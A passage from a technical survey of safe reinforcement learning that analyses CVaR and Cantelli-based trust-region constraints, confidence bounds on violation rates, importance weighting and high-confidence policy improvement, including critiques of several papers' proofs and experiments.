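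A trust-region update needs μ and σ for a policy that nobody has run. CPO's surrogate predicts the mean, but the variance, E[C²] − μ², also requires the second moment E[C²]. This is harder to predict because squaring the total cost produces products of costs from different steps. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, avoid these products by penalizing the variance of single-step rewards. They prove that this variance divided by (1 − γ)² bounds the variance of the total, but at γ = 0.99 the bound is 10,000 times the single-step variance, and their method imposes no budget. Kim and Oh keep the products by assigning each step its squared cost plus 2γ times its cost times the expected future cost, and discounting by γ² instead of γ. This gives a surrogate for E[C²] of the same kind as CPO's surrogate for the mean.

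Their main theorem bounds the new policy's CVaR by

predicted μ + k × predicted σ + a coefficient × the largest TV in any state.

The coefficient contains CPO's term for the mean and another term for the second moment, divided by the new policy's standard deviation.

The printed bound on the second moment is too small. To bound the change in expected future cost, the proof uses the largest future cost under the old policy, which is close to zero if that policy hardly ever incurs a cost. For example, suppose a system has one state and γ = 0.9, the old policy practically never incurs a cost, and the new one incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 at each step. The bound is then 0.98, but the true second moment is 1.47. Using the largest future cost that can follow any single action would fix this step.

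In practice, Kim and Oh drop the TV term and limit the average KL(old‖new) instead, for the same reason as CPO. Their constraint then applies only to the predicted CVaR, which the algorithm minimizes if no policy in the trust region meets the limit. CPO still has a worst-case bound after this change because its bound on the excess depends on the average divergence. Kim and Oh's theorem depends on the largest divergence in any state, which a limit on the average does not control, so even a corrected theorem would not usefully bound the CVaR after a practical update.

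The experiments still favour the method. Kim and Oh trained three simulated robots to reach goals while avoiding eight hazard areas, with five random seeds per method. TRC's robots spent 0.2% to 0.4% of their steps in violation, compared with 1.1% to 2.1% for CPO. Kim and Oh tried three budgets for CPO and reported the best result. TRC also had the highest score on every task. The score is the reward divided by one plus the number of violations. The paper's headline improvement of 1.93 times is the average of three ratios of these scores and one ratio of rewards, 3.91, from a real wheeled robot.

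That robot ran ten episodes under each of three policies without further training. It hit an obstacle in four episodes under CPO and in none under TRC. A third method, WCSAC, also had no collisions, but its reward was slightly negative. WCSAC uses the same Gaussian formula as TRC but replaces the trust region with an adjustable penalty, so its low reward probably reflects its update method. With no collisions in ten episodes, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

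The paper's finding that TRC satisfied its constraint is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kim and Oh calculated the reported CVaR from the mean and variance of the violation counts, using the Gaussian formula again. If the true tail were heavier than a Gaussian's, this check could miss it.

### A trust region for old data

TRC discards its episodes after each update. Later the same year, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) adapted it to learn from a buffer of episodes from earlier policies. Likelihood ratios correct for the difference in actions between the buffer and the candidate policy. The remaining error is bounded by a product of two distances, one from the buffer's policy to the candidate and one from the current policy to the candidate.

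The trust region therefore has to shrink as the current policy moves away from its data. If K is the KL(buffer‖current), the update must satisfy

KL(current‖new) ≤ δ + K/2 − √(K(δ + K/4)).

With fresh data, K is zero and the limit is δ. The limit falls to 0.38δ when K equals δ, and to about 0.08δ when K is ten times δ. Kim and Oh again replace the largest divergence with an average and drop the error term from the constraint. Their proof also has a gap, because it divides by the predicted CVaR where it should divide by the sum of two standard deviations. For a Gaussian cost with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, the predicted CVaR is about 18 and the sum is about 10.

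The experiments tested the effect of the CVaR constraint directly by setting d to 100%, which turns CVaR into the mean and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Over five seeds, the version with d = 12.5% had fewer total violations than the mean-cost version in three of five simulated tasks and a similar number in the other two. Scores were similar overall, though the mean-cost version scored higher on a running task. Both versions used the same numerical limit, which is stricter when applied to CVaR, so a tighter limit on the mean might have achieved some of the same reduction.

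On one navigation task, raising the amount of data per update from 2,000 to 10,000 steps also cut total violations from 85,211 to 27,951, while reward fell from 17.1 to 14.6. In another comparison, feeding buffered episodes to the original TRC as though they were fresh produced more violations than the corrected method.

The Gaussian formula is one of three common ways to estimate CVaR in this literature, according to *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024). A second treats v in the minimum formula above as an extra variable. For any fixed v, the formula contains an ordinary expectation, which makes it easier to optimize. The 2024 paper builds on this idea and proves convergence to the best policy when states and actions are few enough to list in a table. The third averages the risk over individual states. In the paper's navigation experiments, a method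 of this kind earned the highest reward but exceeded the cost thresholds, probably because the average understates the risk of the whole episode.

### A bound without the Gaussian

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, also use the mean and variance but make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Their algorithm, Canary, relies on Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. For any λ > 0,

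P(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + λ²).

For any u ≥ 0, an episode with C − μ ≥ λ has (C − μ + u)² ≥ (λ + u)². The average of (C − μ + u)² is σ² + u², so by Markov's inequality the probability of such an episode is at most (σ² + u²)/(λ + u)². Choosing u = σ²/λ minimizes this bound and gives the result, σ²/(σ² + λ²).

If episode cost has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is 25, then λ = 15 and Cantelli's inequality allows up to 25/(25 + 225) = 10% of episodes to reach the limit. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds it about 0.13% of the time. The 10% bound is attained by a system with a cost of 25 in one episode out of ten and 8.33 in the others, which has the same mean and standard deviation.

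Setting the Cantelli bound to at most d and rearranging gives the constraint that Canary imposes:

(1/d − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², together with μ ≤ ℓ.

The second condition is necessary because the first squares the difference between the limit and the mean cost, which removes its sign. With d = 2% and ℓ = 25, a policy with mean cost 60 and standard deviation 5 satisfies the first condition with equality, although nearly all its episodes exceed the limit.

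Taking square roots turns the constraint into μ + kσ ≤ ℓ with k = √(1/d − 1). TRC's constraint has the same form, so the two methods differ mainly in how many standard deviations they require between the mean and the limit:

| Tail share d | Gaussian VaR | Gaussian CVaR (TRC) | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.15 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.06 | 4.36 |
| 2% | 2.05 | 2.42 | 7.00 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

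### The worst-case violation theorem

Canary also needs a surrogate for the second moment, which it computes from past costs. Each step's charge is its squared cost plus twice its cost times the total cost of earlier steps. If two steps cost 3 and 4 without discounting, the charges are 9 and 16 + 24, which add up to 49, the square of the total cost, 7. Canary adds the running total and the current discount factor to the state. Kim and Oh instead multiply by expected future cost, which changes whenever the policy does and adds a term to their error bound. Canary's charge depends only on the enlarged state, the action and the step's cost, so CPO's bound applies to it directly.

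The constraint also contains μ², which is not an expected sum of step costs. Tangri and Calliess square the predicted mean and bound the resulting error separately. Let ε be the largest average cost advantage, as before, and ε₂ the same quantity for the squared cost. An update that satisfies the surrogate constraints and keeps the average KL(new‖old) within δ then has

(1/d − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ K[(1/d − 1)ε₂ + 2|ℓ|ε + (2ε/d)(|μ_old| + ε/(1 − γ))],

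where K is now √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)², the factor in CPO's worst-case excess. The new mean is at most ℓ + Kε. When no policy in the trust region can meet the constraints, Canary first brings the predicted mean within the limit and then minimizes the Cantelli surrogate. The bound on the Cantelli constraint does not cover these recovery steps.

The theorem bounds a difference between squared costs, not the violation probability, and the bound is usually vacuous. For example, with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1, d = 2%, ℓ = 25 and an old mean of 10, the right side exceeds 280,000 even if ε₂ is zero, while the left side cannot exceed 122,500 when each step's cost is between 0 and 1. Tangri and Calliess used undiscounted costs in their experiments, for which the bound is infinite.

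### Canary's experiments

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with d = 2% and 30 seeds. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot that has to run forward on a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. The baselines were PPO, which ignores costs, CPO with a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit, and two CVaR methods, CPPO and CVaR-CPO. Each cell gives the average violation rate over the second half of training, the share of seeds whose rate was within 2%, and the reward:

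| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%; 100%; 81 | 1.1%; 87%; 4.0 | 1.6%; 87%; 0.67 |
| CPO | 3.0%; 0%; 203 | 6.0%; 0%; 12.1 | 4.1%; 7%; 0.96 |
| CPPO | 4.8%; 3%; 48 | 4.5%; 47%; 7.3 | 35.4%; 0%; 1.0 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%; 0%; 123 | 1.5%; 87%; 6.4 | 2.0%; 53%; 0.93 |
| PPO | 69.4%; 0%; 1,321 | 51.2%; 0%; 69.0 | 30.8%; 0%; 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task, but four of its 30 seeds exceeded the budget on PointGoal and four on IcyLake. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO kept the same share of seeds within the budget and earned a somewhat higher average reward, though the difference is small compared with the variation between seeds. On EcoAnt, CPO earned two and a half times Canary's reward but exceeded the budget. No method's violation rate on EcoAnt was just under the 2% budget, so the results don't show how much reward a policy that used the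 whole budget would earn.

Canary had low violation rates on EcoAnt and PointGoal even though every seed ended up outside the Cantelli constraint in its own optimization problem. The constraint requires the mean to be at least 7 standard deviations from the limit, but the typical distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Violations stayed rare because Cantelli's inequality is loose for the cost distributions that occurred. At those distances it allows violation rates of up to 2.6% and 3.8%, but the observed rates were 0.2% and 1.1%.

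The Gaussian assumption fits the same figures much worse. A Gaussian tail would predict violation rates of about one in two billion on EcoAnt and three in ten million on PointGoal. Tangri and Calliess estimate that these rates are too low by factors of two million and thirty thousand, respectively. TRC's experiments used the Gaussian assumption much closer to the mean, at 1.65 standard deviations, where the possible error is smaller. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by that much 5% of the time, and Cantelli's inequality allows at most 27%. Neither group tested its method against the other's.

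### What the mean and variance leave out

With d = 2% and a limit of 25, Canary's Cantelli constraint rejects the steady system, although none of its episodes costs more than 15. The system has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, so it would need a limit of 45. TRC's Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 22.1 and accepts it. But TRC would also accept the system that reaches 25 in one episode out of ten, because the two have the same mean and standard deviation. No test that uses only those two numbers can accept the first system and reject the second. For rare, severe failures, the Cantelli constraint seems the better default, because its errors reduce reward, while the Gaussian formula's errors can leave most of the risk undetected. However, a task may have no policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint even when many satisfy the chance constraint.

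Cantelli's advantage also depends on knowing the true mean and variance. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that their bounds omit the error in estimating advantages and moments. They show that if most episodes incur some cost, estimates of the Cantelli constraint stay stable relative to its size as d shrinks. Estimates based on violation counts or CVaR become noisier. But their proof assumes that rare episodes do not dominate the moments, and in the erratic system, disasters account for 98% of the second moment. An estimate of that moment from N episodes has a relative variance of about 47/N, only slightly below the 49/N for counting disasters.

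A sample of 100 episodes from that system has a 13% chance of containing no disasters. In that case, the estimated mean is 5 and the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the policy passes the Cantelli test for any limit above 5.

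## Confidence bounds when costs are estimated from samples

Observing 30 violations in 1,000 episodes doesn't prove that the true rate is 3%, because a policy with a true rate of 4% would produce 30 or fewer violations in about 6% of such samples. The trust-region conditions above assume that the current rate is known exactly, so the operators need to replace it, and every other unknown in the conditions, with an upper bound that the true value exceeds only with small probability.

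### What the data can supply

The exact condition for a safe update depends on the current cost, the surrogate's predicted change in cost, and the average KL and the largest average cost advantage ε, which together set the divergence penalty. The current cost is an ordinary average, so the operators can estimate it from the recorded episodes.

The predicted change also depends on cost advantages, which the operators can't observe, but they can use the cost that followed each action instead. Let w_t be the likelihood ratio of the action at step t, and G_t the discounted cost from that step to the end of the episode. On average, the sum of γ^t(w_t − 1)G_t over an episode equals the predicted change. Many implementations replace G_t with a learned prediction of future cost. This reduces noise, but the prediction may be systematically wrong, and a confidence bound on a sample average doesn't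 account for that error.

The KL divergence between the two policies is easier to estimate than the costs. Both policies are available as programs, so the operators can compute the divergence in any given state directly. They only have to estimate its average over the states visited, and they don't need that estimate if they limit the divergence in every state.

ε has to come from an assumption, because the worst state may be one that no episode reached. One safe assumption uses the range of the costs. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected future costs of two actions in the same state differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so ε is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest TV in any state. With γ = 0.99 and a TV of at most 0.01 everywhere, ε is at most 1. The divergence penalty can then reach 198, but the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the penalty to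 1 requires a TV of about 0.0007 in every state.

Let Ĵ, Ŝ and D̂ be the sample estimates of the current cost, the predicted change and the average KL. The condition that the operators can check is

(Ĵ + w_J) + (Ŝ + w_S) + √2·γε/(1 − γ)² × √(D̂ + w_D) ≤ d.

Each confidence width w has its own error probability, and the three must add up to at most η. The chance that at least one estimate is off by more than its width is then at most η, even when all three come from the same episodes. This applies only to a candidate chosen before the episodes were drawn, because searching for the candidate with the lowest estimated cost tends to select one whose cost is underestimated.

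Dividing η among several estimates widens each bound only slightly, because most widths grow with √ln(1/η). Splitting η = 0.05 into three equal shares makes the Hoeffding widths given below 17% larger. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) certify a policy's performance on a new task from separate bounds on many sampled tasks, 200 of them in one experiment. They allow an overall error probability of 0.01 and give each task's bound 0.0001, which widens a Hoeffding bound by only 41%. Their theorem also allows for a few of the bounds to fail.

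### Four upper limits for the same 30 violations

Let p̂ be the average cost in n independent episodes, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least 1 − η, the true mean is at most

p̂ + √(ln(1/η)/(2n)).

For 1,000 episodes and η = 0.05, the width is 3.9 percentage points, so the upper limit is 6.9%. The width would be the same with 0 violations or 500, because the inequality allows for the largest variance possible for a cost between 0 and 1, which is 1/4. Pinsker's inequality is loose for the same reason when violations are rare.

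Bennett's inequality uses the true variance V and has a width of √(2V·ln(1/η)/n) + ln(1/η)/(3n). At a rate of 3% the variance is about 0.029, and the limit would be 4.4%. But nobody who is unsure of the rate knows the variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, solve this by proving that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by more than √(2·ln(1/η)/(n − 1)) with probability at most η. Giving half of η to this statement and half to Bennett's inequality yields the empirical Bernstein bound,

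p̂ + √(2V̂·ln(2/η)/n) + 7·ln(2/η)/(3(n − 1)),

where V̂ is the sample variance. The limit for the running example is 5.3%. Most of the increase over 4.4% is in the last term, whose coefficient rises from 1/3 to 7/3 to cover the uncertainty about the variance. The last term shrinks with n and the other only with √n, so the penalty for not knowing the variance fades as data accumulate.

When each episode's cost is 0 or 1, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, so an upper limit on the violation rate can be computed without a concentration inequality. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit is the violation rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of violations or fewer is η. For 30 violations in 1,000 episodes, it is 4.05%. Schnitzer and colleagues give the equivalent lower limit on a success rate, which here would be computed from the 970 episodes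 without violations, and call it a safe default for binary outcomes.

Chittepu and colleagues use Student's t for their safety test. Its upper limit is p̂ + ts/√n, where s is the sample standard deviation and t is a quantile of the t distribution, here 1.65. The result, 3.9%, is the lowest of the four, but the method is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed. Their alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, requires costs with a natural range, but their costs are scores from a learned model and have none.

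| Bound | Assumption besides independent episodes | Upper limit for 30 violations | Largest count with a limit below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Cost between 0 and 1 | 6.9% | 11 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Cost between 0 and 1 | 5.3% | 27 |
| Exact binomial | Cost 0 or 1, same rate in every episode | 4.1% | 38 |
| Student's t | Normally distributed sample mean | 3.9% | 39 |

Only the exact binomial bound guarantees some slack under the 5% budget without relying on an approximation. With 12 violations in 400 episodes, its upper limit is below 5%. If the observed rate stayed at 3%, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 3,750 episodes to bring the limit down to 5%, and the empirical Bernstein bound would require about 1,250.

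At this sample size the t bound's error is small. If the true violation rate were just over 5%, using the bound would lead to approving the policy in about 6% of samples instead of the nominal 5%. But the bound can be far too low when violations are rarer. A policy with a 1% violation rate has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without a violation. In that case the sample standard deviation and the t limit are both zero, while the exact binomial limit is 3.0%.

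All four bounds need independent episodes. Suppose a warehouse robot breaks the rule in every episode in 3% of warehouses and never in the others. If the 1,000 episodes are 50 from each of 20 warehouses, there is a 54% chance that they include no violations, which would give an exact binomial limit of 0.3%, a tenth of the true rate. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that episodes from one task are independent only given the task. To bound the probability of a violation in the next episode in a new warehouse, an operator needs to record each episode in a different warehouse or use a method that, like theirs, treats variation between warehouses separately from variation within them.

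Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound still hold when independent episodes have different expected costs. In that case, they bound the average of those expected costs.

### How far 1,000 episodes let the policy move

Rounding the exact binomial limit up to 4.1% leaves 0.9 percentage points of slack below the 5% risk budget. By Pinsker's inequality, a new policy stays within the budget if the KL divergence between its episode distribution and the old one is at most 2 × 0.009² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Using the binary KL bound instead allows a larger radius of about 10⁻³ for KL(new‖old).

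When the rate was known to be exactly 3%, Pinsker's radius was 8 × 10⁻⁴ and the binary radius was 5.7 × 10⁻³. Uncertainty about the rate shrinks both to between a fifth and a sixth of those values. In the two-action example, the binary radius now lets the probability of the bold action rise from 0.3 to about 0.32, and Pinsker's radius lets it rise to about 0.308. The candidate with a probability of 0.5 is far outside both regions.

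More data increases the radius, but with diminishing returns. With 300 violations in 10,000 episodes, the exact limit is 3.3% and the binary radius is about 3.9 × 10⁻³, four times the radius with a tenth of the data. No amount of data about the old policy can raise the radius above 5.7 × 10⁻³.

These radii use all of the error probability η for the estimate of the current violation rate. This is valid if the operators can guarantee a limit on the KL divergence by construction, for instance by enforcing it in every state. If they also have to estimate the divergence, they could split η and give each estimate an error probability of 0.025, which raises the exact binomial limit to about 4.3%.

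### Weighting old episodes by their likelihood ratios

A divergence limit uses only the number of violations in the recorded episodes, while importance weighting also uses the actions taken in each one. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the actions in an episode to get a weight W, then averages W × C over the episodes, where C is the episode's cost. An episode with probability P_old under the old policy and P_new under the new one contributes P_old × (P_new/P_old) × C = P_new × C to the expected value. The average therefore has the correct expected value for the new policy, including the effect of the states it visits, and needs no divergence penalty.

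For the candidate that takes the bold action with probability 0.5, each violation counts as 5/3, as before, and the upper limits grow by the same factor. The exact binomial limit becomes 6.8% and the empirical Bernstein limit 8.9%, so the operators cannot approve it. They can approve a probability of up to about 0.37, compared with 0.32 under the KL radius. A more cautious candidate that takes the bold action with probability 0.2 has an exact binomial limit of 2.7%, even though it also differs from the old policy. The exact binomial bound applies here only because all violations have the same weight. When the weights vary, the operators need a bound for general bounded costs.

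A cap on the likelihood ratio makes such a bound much tighter. If C is between 0 and 1 and no episode's weight exceeds β, every W × C is between 0 and β, which supplies the range for Hoeffding's inequality and for the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound. The cap also limits the variance, because

average of (WC)² ≤ β × average of WC = β × the new policy's cost.

The variance is therefore also small when violations are rare. With β = 5/3 and a new rate of 5%, it is at most about 0.08.

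Without a cap on the weights, an estimate of the new policy's violation rate from old episodes can be useless even when the two policies are close in total variation. In the earlier case, the probability of the bold action rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and the violation rate rises from 0.01% to 1%. About 90% of samples of 1,000 old episodes contain no violations and give an estimate of zero. In most of the others, a single violation with a weight of 100 gives an estimate of 10%. The variance is about 100 times what it would be if the operators sampled from the new policy, so 1,000 old episodes are worth about ten new ones. A limit on KL(new‖old) doesn't fully prevent this. With a limit of 0.01, the probability of the bold action could still rise from 0.001 to about 0.008, a ratio of 8.

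Engineers often truncate large weights in the estimate instead of capping the policy's ratios. When the quantity being estimated is never negative, truncation can only lower the expected estimate. This is cautious for a reward, but it can make a policy look safer than it is when the quantity is a cost. The operators can instead estimate the share of clean episodes with truncated weights and subtract a lower confidence limit on that share from 1. This gives a valid upper limit on the violation rate, but the limit can be very loose. In the example with the rare bold action, truncation at 2 gives a limit of almost 10% even with unlimited data, although the true rate is 1%.

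### Why long episodes make the weights unusable

An episode's weight is a product with one factor per step. Suppose a system chooses between the two actions at every step and the new policy raises the probability of the bold action from 0.3 to 0.35. The largest possible ratio at one step is 7/6, and the average squared ratio under the old policy is 1.012. Both are harmless, but over an episode they multiply:

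| Steps per episode | Largest weight | Average squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 5 million | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁶⁷ | 138,000 |

A common rule of thumb divides the number of episodes by the average squared weight to get an effective sample size. This is about 300 for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, but less than one for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The confidence bounds become too wide to be useful at shorter episode lengths, because they depend on the largest possible weight. At 100 steps, Hoeffding's bound on the violation rate, which cannot exceed 1, has a width of about 190,000.

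The surrogate avoids these products by using only one ratio per action, but its confidence width can still be large. With γ = 0.99, step costs between 0 and 1, and every ratio between 0.95 and 1.05, one episode can contribute anywhere from −500 to 500 to the predicted change. With 1,000 episodes, the Hoeffding width is 39, while the maximum discounted cost is only 100. Reducing the width to 1 would take 1.5 million episodes. The empirical Bernstein width for 1,000 episodes is at least 8.6, even if the sample variance is zero. Operators must therefore choose between a correction whose variance grows exponentially with episode length and a surrogate whose worst-case penalty grows with the square of the horizon 1/(1 − γ).

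### A trust region that shrinks where the data are noisy

So far, the operators have checked a given candidate. An algorithm can also account for the noise when it computes the update. *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization* (Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras, 2021) introduces UA-TRPO, which does this for reward by modifying TRPO. TRPO estimates the gradient (the direction and rate of steepest increase in reward) from samples and treats the estimate as exact.

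Let x be the change in the policy's k parameters, ĝ the gradient estimated from n independent samples, and F the matrix that TRPO uses to approximate the KL as ½xᵀFx. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of a single gradient sample. If the samples' tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, then with probability at least 1 − η the reward rises by at least

ĝ·x − γε/(1 − γ)² × √(xᵀFx) − σR_n × √(xᵀΣx),

where R_n² = (k + 2√(k·ln(1/η)) + 2·ln(1/η))/n, σ measures how heavy the tails are, and ε refers to reward advantages. The last term is new and covers the error in the gradient. The whole expression is accurate only up to the linear and quadratic approximations that TRPO makes.

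Queeney and colleagues then combine the two penalties into a single trust region,

½xᵀ(F + cR_n²Σ)x ≤ δ.

The region shrinks when n is small, especially in directions where the gradient samples vary widely. With c = 0, it reduces to TRPO's region.

The policies in Queeney and colleagues' experiments had about 5,000 parameters. For 1,000 independent samples and η = 0.05, R_n is then about 2.3. A Gaussian confidence limit for a single direction fixed in advance would need a factor of only 0.05. R_n is larger because its bound covers every direction at once, which lets the algorithm choose the update with the same samples it used to estimate the gradient. Because such a large factor would make the steps very small, they instead set c to 0.0006, which makes the average KL per update equal to TRPO's. This keeps the theoretical shape of the region but gives up the guarantee.

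The experiments compared TRPO and UA-TRPO on four simulated locomotion tasks, with 50 runs per task and an update after every 1,000 steps. A batch this small can be a single episode, whose steps are not independent. The KL itself proved hard to estimate from so little data. Almost 40% of the updates that TRPO proposed had at least twice the intended KL, and almost 20% had at least three times. TRPO's line search shortens such steps afterwards. UA-TRPO's proposals were close to the intended KL because it moves only in directions for which the samples contain information about the KL. Its average reward was higher than TRPO's on one unstable task, and the differences on the other three were not statistically significant.

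A cost budget requires more than this smaller region. The covariance matrix has to come from samples of the cost gradient, because the cost estimates may disagree in a direction where the reward estimates agree. The noise term also changes sign, since the operators need an upper bound on cost. A guarantee of improvement only compares the new policy with the old one, but a budget is an absolute limit, so the condition must also include the current cost. That cost has its own confidence width, which doesn't shrink when the step does. If the upper limit on the current cost is above d, as Hoeffding's is in the running example, a smaller step does not help, and only an update with a large enough certified decrease in cost can pass.

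### Choosing the step and the batch together

Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, avoid the approximation error by using a bound that holds for steps of any size. They consider policies for which the gradient of the expected reward cannot change by more than L per unit of parameter change. Then a step x changes the reward by at least x·g − (L/2)‖x‖², where g is the true gradient. They calculate L for two common families of policies. One is the softmax policy, which turns scores that are linear in the parameters into action probabilities. With features of length at most φ, temperature τ and rewards of at most R in absolute value,

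L = 2φ²R/(τ²(1 − γ)²) × (3 + 4γ/(1 − γ)).

Suppose that with probability at least 1 − η, the gradient estimated from N episodes is within e/√N of the true one. If ‖ĝ‖ is no larger than e/√N, the true gradient may be zero or point elsewhere, and no step along ĝ has a guaranteed gain. For larger batches, the best guarantee comes from multiplying ĝ by the step size

(1/L)(1 − e/(√N·‖ĝ‖)).

The step size approaches 1/L as the batch size N grows and falls to zero when the noise is as large as the estimated gradient. To get the largest guaranteed improvement per episode, Papini and colleagues use a constant step size of 1/(2L) and a batch of N = 4e²/‖ĝ‖² episodes. The reward then rises by at least ‖ĝ‖²/(8L). Batches get larger near the optimum, where the gradient is small.

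The worst-case constants make this very slow. With γ = 0.99 and φ, τ and R all equal to 1, L is about 8 million. For η = 0.05 and the less noisy of the two gradient estimators that Papini et al. analyse, e is about 8,900. If the estimated gradient has length 100, one update requires 32,000 episodes and guarantees a gain of 0.00016, when the best possible reward is 100. Papini et al. acknowledge that the number of samples is a concern.

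The algorithm also checks the batch condition after every new episode and stops as soon as it is met. But its error bound holds only for a batch size fixed in advance, and repeated checks can stop the sampling when noise makes the gradient look large. Fixing N before each update and using the variable step size avoids this problem.

Papini and colleagues require that reward never falls, and leave fixed thresholds to future work. Applied directly to cost, their requirement would forbid any increase, and the operators in the two-action example could never raise the probability of the bold action. A budget allows cost to rise as long as some slack remains. The same smoothness bound gives a condition for this. Let U be an upper confidence limit on the current cost, ĝ_C the estimated cost gradient, and s the length of a step in a direction u of length 1. The new cost is at most d if

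U + s(u·ĝ_C + e/√N) + (L/2)s² ≤ d,

where R in the formulas for L and e is now the largest cost of a step, and U and the gradient bound share η. Because the gradient bound covers every direction, the algorithm can choose u to increase reward using the same episodes.

When U is below d, a short enough step always satisfies this condition, however noisy the gradient, so the batch only needs enough episodes to bring U below d. With no slack, the step must reduce the estimated cost faster than e/√N. If the step points straight down the cost gradient, this is the same as Papini and colleagues' batch condition.

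Consider the constants from the example above, with a slack of 1 and a direction in which the estimated cost does not change. If the gradient bound has an error probability of 0.025, 1,000 episodes allow a step of length 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. Knowing the gradient exactly would raise this only to 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, so the step is short mainly because of the worst-case value of L rather than the noise. For a step this short, the KL in any state is at most about 10⁻⁷.

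The noise matters more when η is small. Papini and colleagues derive e from Chebyshev's inequality, so it grows as 1/√η rather than √ln(1/η). To allow for 50 updates, an operator might lower the gradient's error probability from 0.025 to 0.0005, which would multiply e by seven and cut the permitted step to 2.6 × 10⁻⁴.

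## Selecting and testing the next policy on limited data

Most of the confidence bounds above hold only if the operators chose the candidate policy before drawing the episodes. A training algorithm instead compares many candidates on the same episodes and keeps the one that scores best, so the estimated cost of that candidate can be much too low.

### Why the best-looking candidate looks too safe

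Suppose each of the operators' 1,000 episodes starts with one of 20 kinds of prompt, with 50 episodes of each kind. The bold action breaks the rule one time in ten whatever the prompt, so the 30 violations are spread among the kinds by chance alone. A typical outcome is four kinds with no violations, seven with one, five with two, three with three and one with four.

Now suppose an algorithm chooses, for each kind of prompt, whether to take the bold action always or never. The bold action earns more, so the algorithm uses it for as many kinds as the estimated violation rate allows, starting with those that have the fewest recorded violations. It selects 15 kinds, which together contain 15 violations. The old policy took the bold action in only 30% of episodes, so each violation is weighted by 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, and the estimated violation rate is 50 in 1,000, exactly on budget. The true rate is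 15/20 × 10% = 7.5%.

If the operators had named the same 15 kinds in advance, the estimate would have averaged 7.5%. It was 2.5 points lower entirely because they picked the kinds that happened to be lucky. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Prinster and colleagues add that it compounds over successive updates, because optimization moves the policy towards actions where data are scarce and estimates are least reliable.

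Testing more candidate policies can raise the chance of approving a bad one, even when each test has its own confidence bound. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) considers a search over two policies, both tested on all the data. Each test wrongly approves a bad policy with probability at most η, but the chance that at least one does can reach 2η. With 20 over-budget candidates and independent tests at η = 0.05, it can reach 64%.

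The correction the search needs depends on how much the candidates differ. The earlier limit of 0.37 on the bold action's probability needs no correction, even though the operators calculated it after seeing the data. Every candidate that raises this one probability multiplies the same count of 30 violations, so a single bound on that count covers them all. There are 2²⁰ policies, about a million, that treat the 20 kinds of prompt separately, and these depend on 20 counts.

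The simplest bound that holds for all candidates at once divides η among them, so each of a million candidates gets an error probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Even a candidate with no violations in its weighted episodes then has an exact binomial upper limit of 5.6% on its violation rate. The bound therefore rejects every policy that takes the bold action for even one kind of prompt, although taking it for ten kinds would stay within the budget.

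The operators could instead test the chosen policy on episodes not used in the search, or calibrate the selection rule by setting its cut-off so that the policies it selects stay within the budget on average.

### Searching on one part of the data and testing on the other

Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. Their algorithm uses the training set to choose a single candidate policy, tests it once on the test set, and returns either that policy or "No Solution Found". They state the requirement as a minimum reward, and the lower confidence bound on the candidate's reward must reach that minimum.

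The search is pessimistic because it accounts for the test. For each policy, it uses the training episodes to predict the lower bound for a sample as large as the test set. If the predicted bound meets the requirement, the policy's score is its estimated reward. Otherwise, the score is the predicted bound. The search therefore returns the policy with the highest estimated reward among those predicted to pass, or the policy predicted to come closest if none are.

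With few episodes, this search still overfits and finds a policy that looks excellent on the training set and then fails the test. This is safe but wastes the data. In a second version of the algorithm, Thomas and colleagues consider only mixtures that take the new policy's action with probability α and the initial policy's with probability 1 − α, and choose α by cross-validation on the training set. In every state, the TV distance between such a mixture and the initial policy is at most α, so the mixtures form a trust region whose radius depends on the data. This restriction is meant to help candidates pass the test, but the guarantee comes only from the test.

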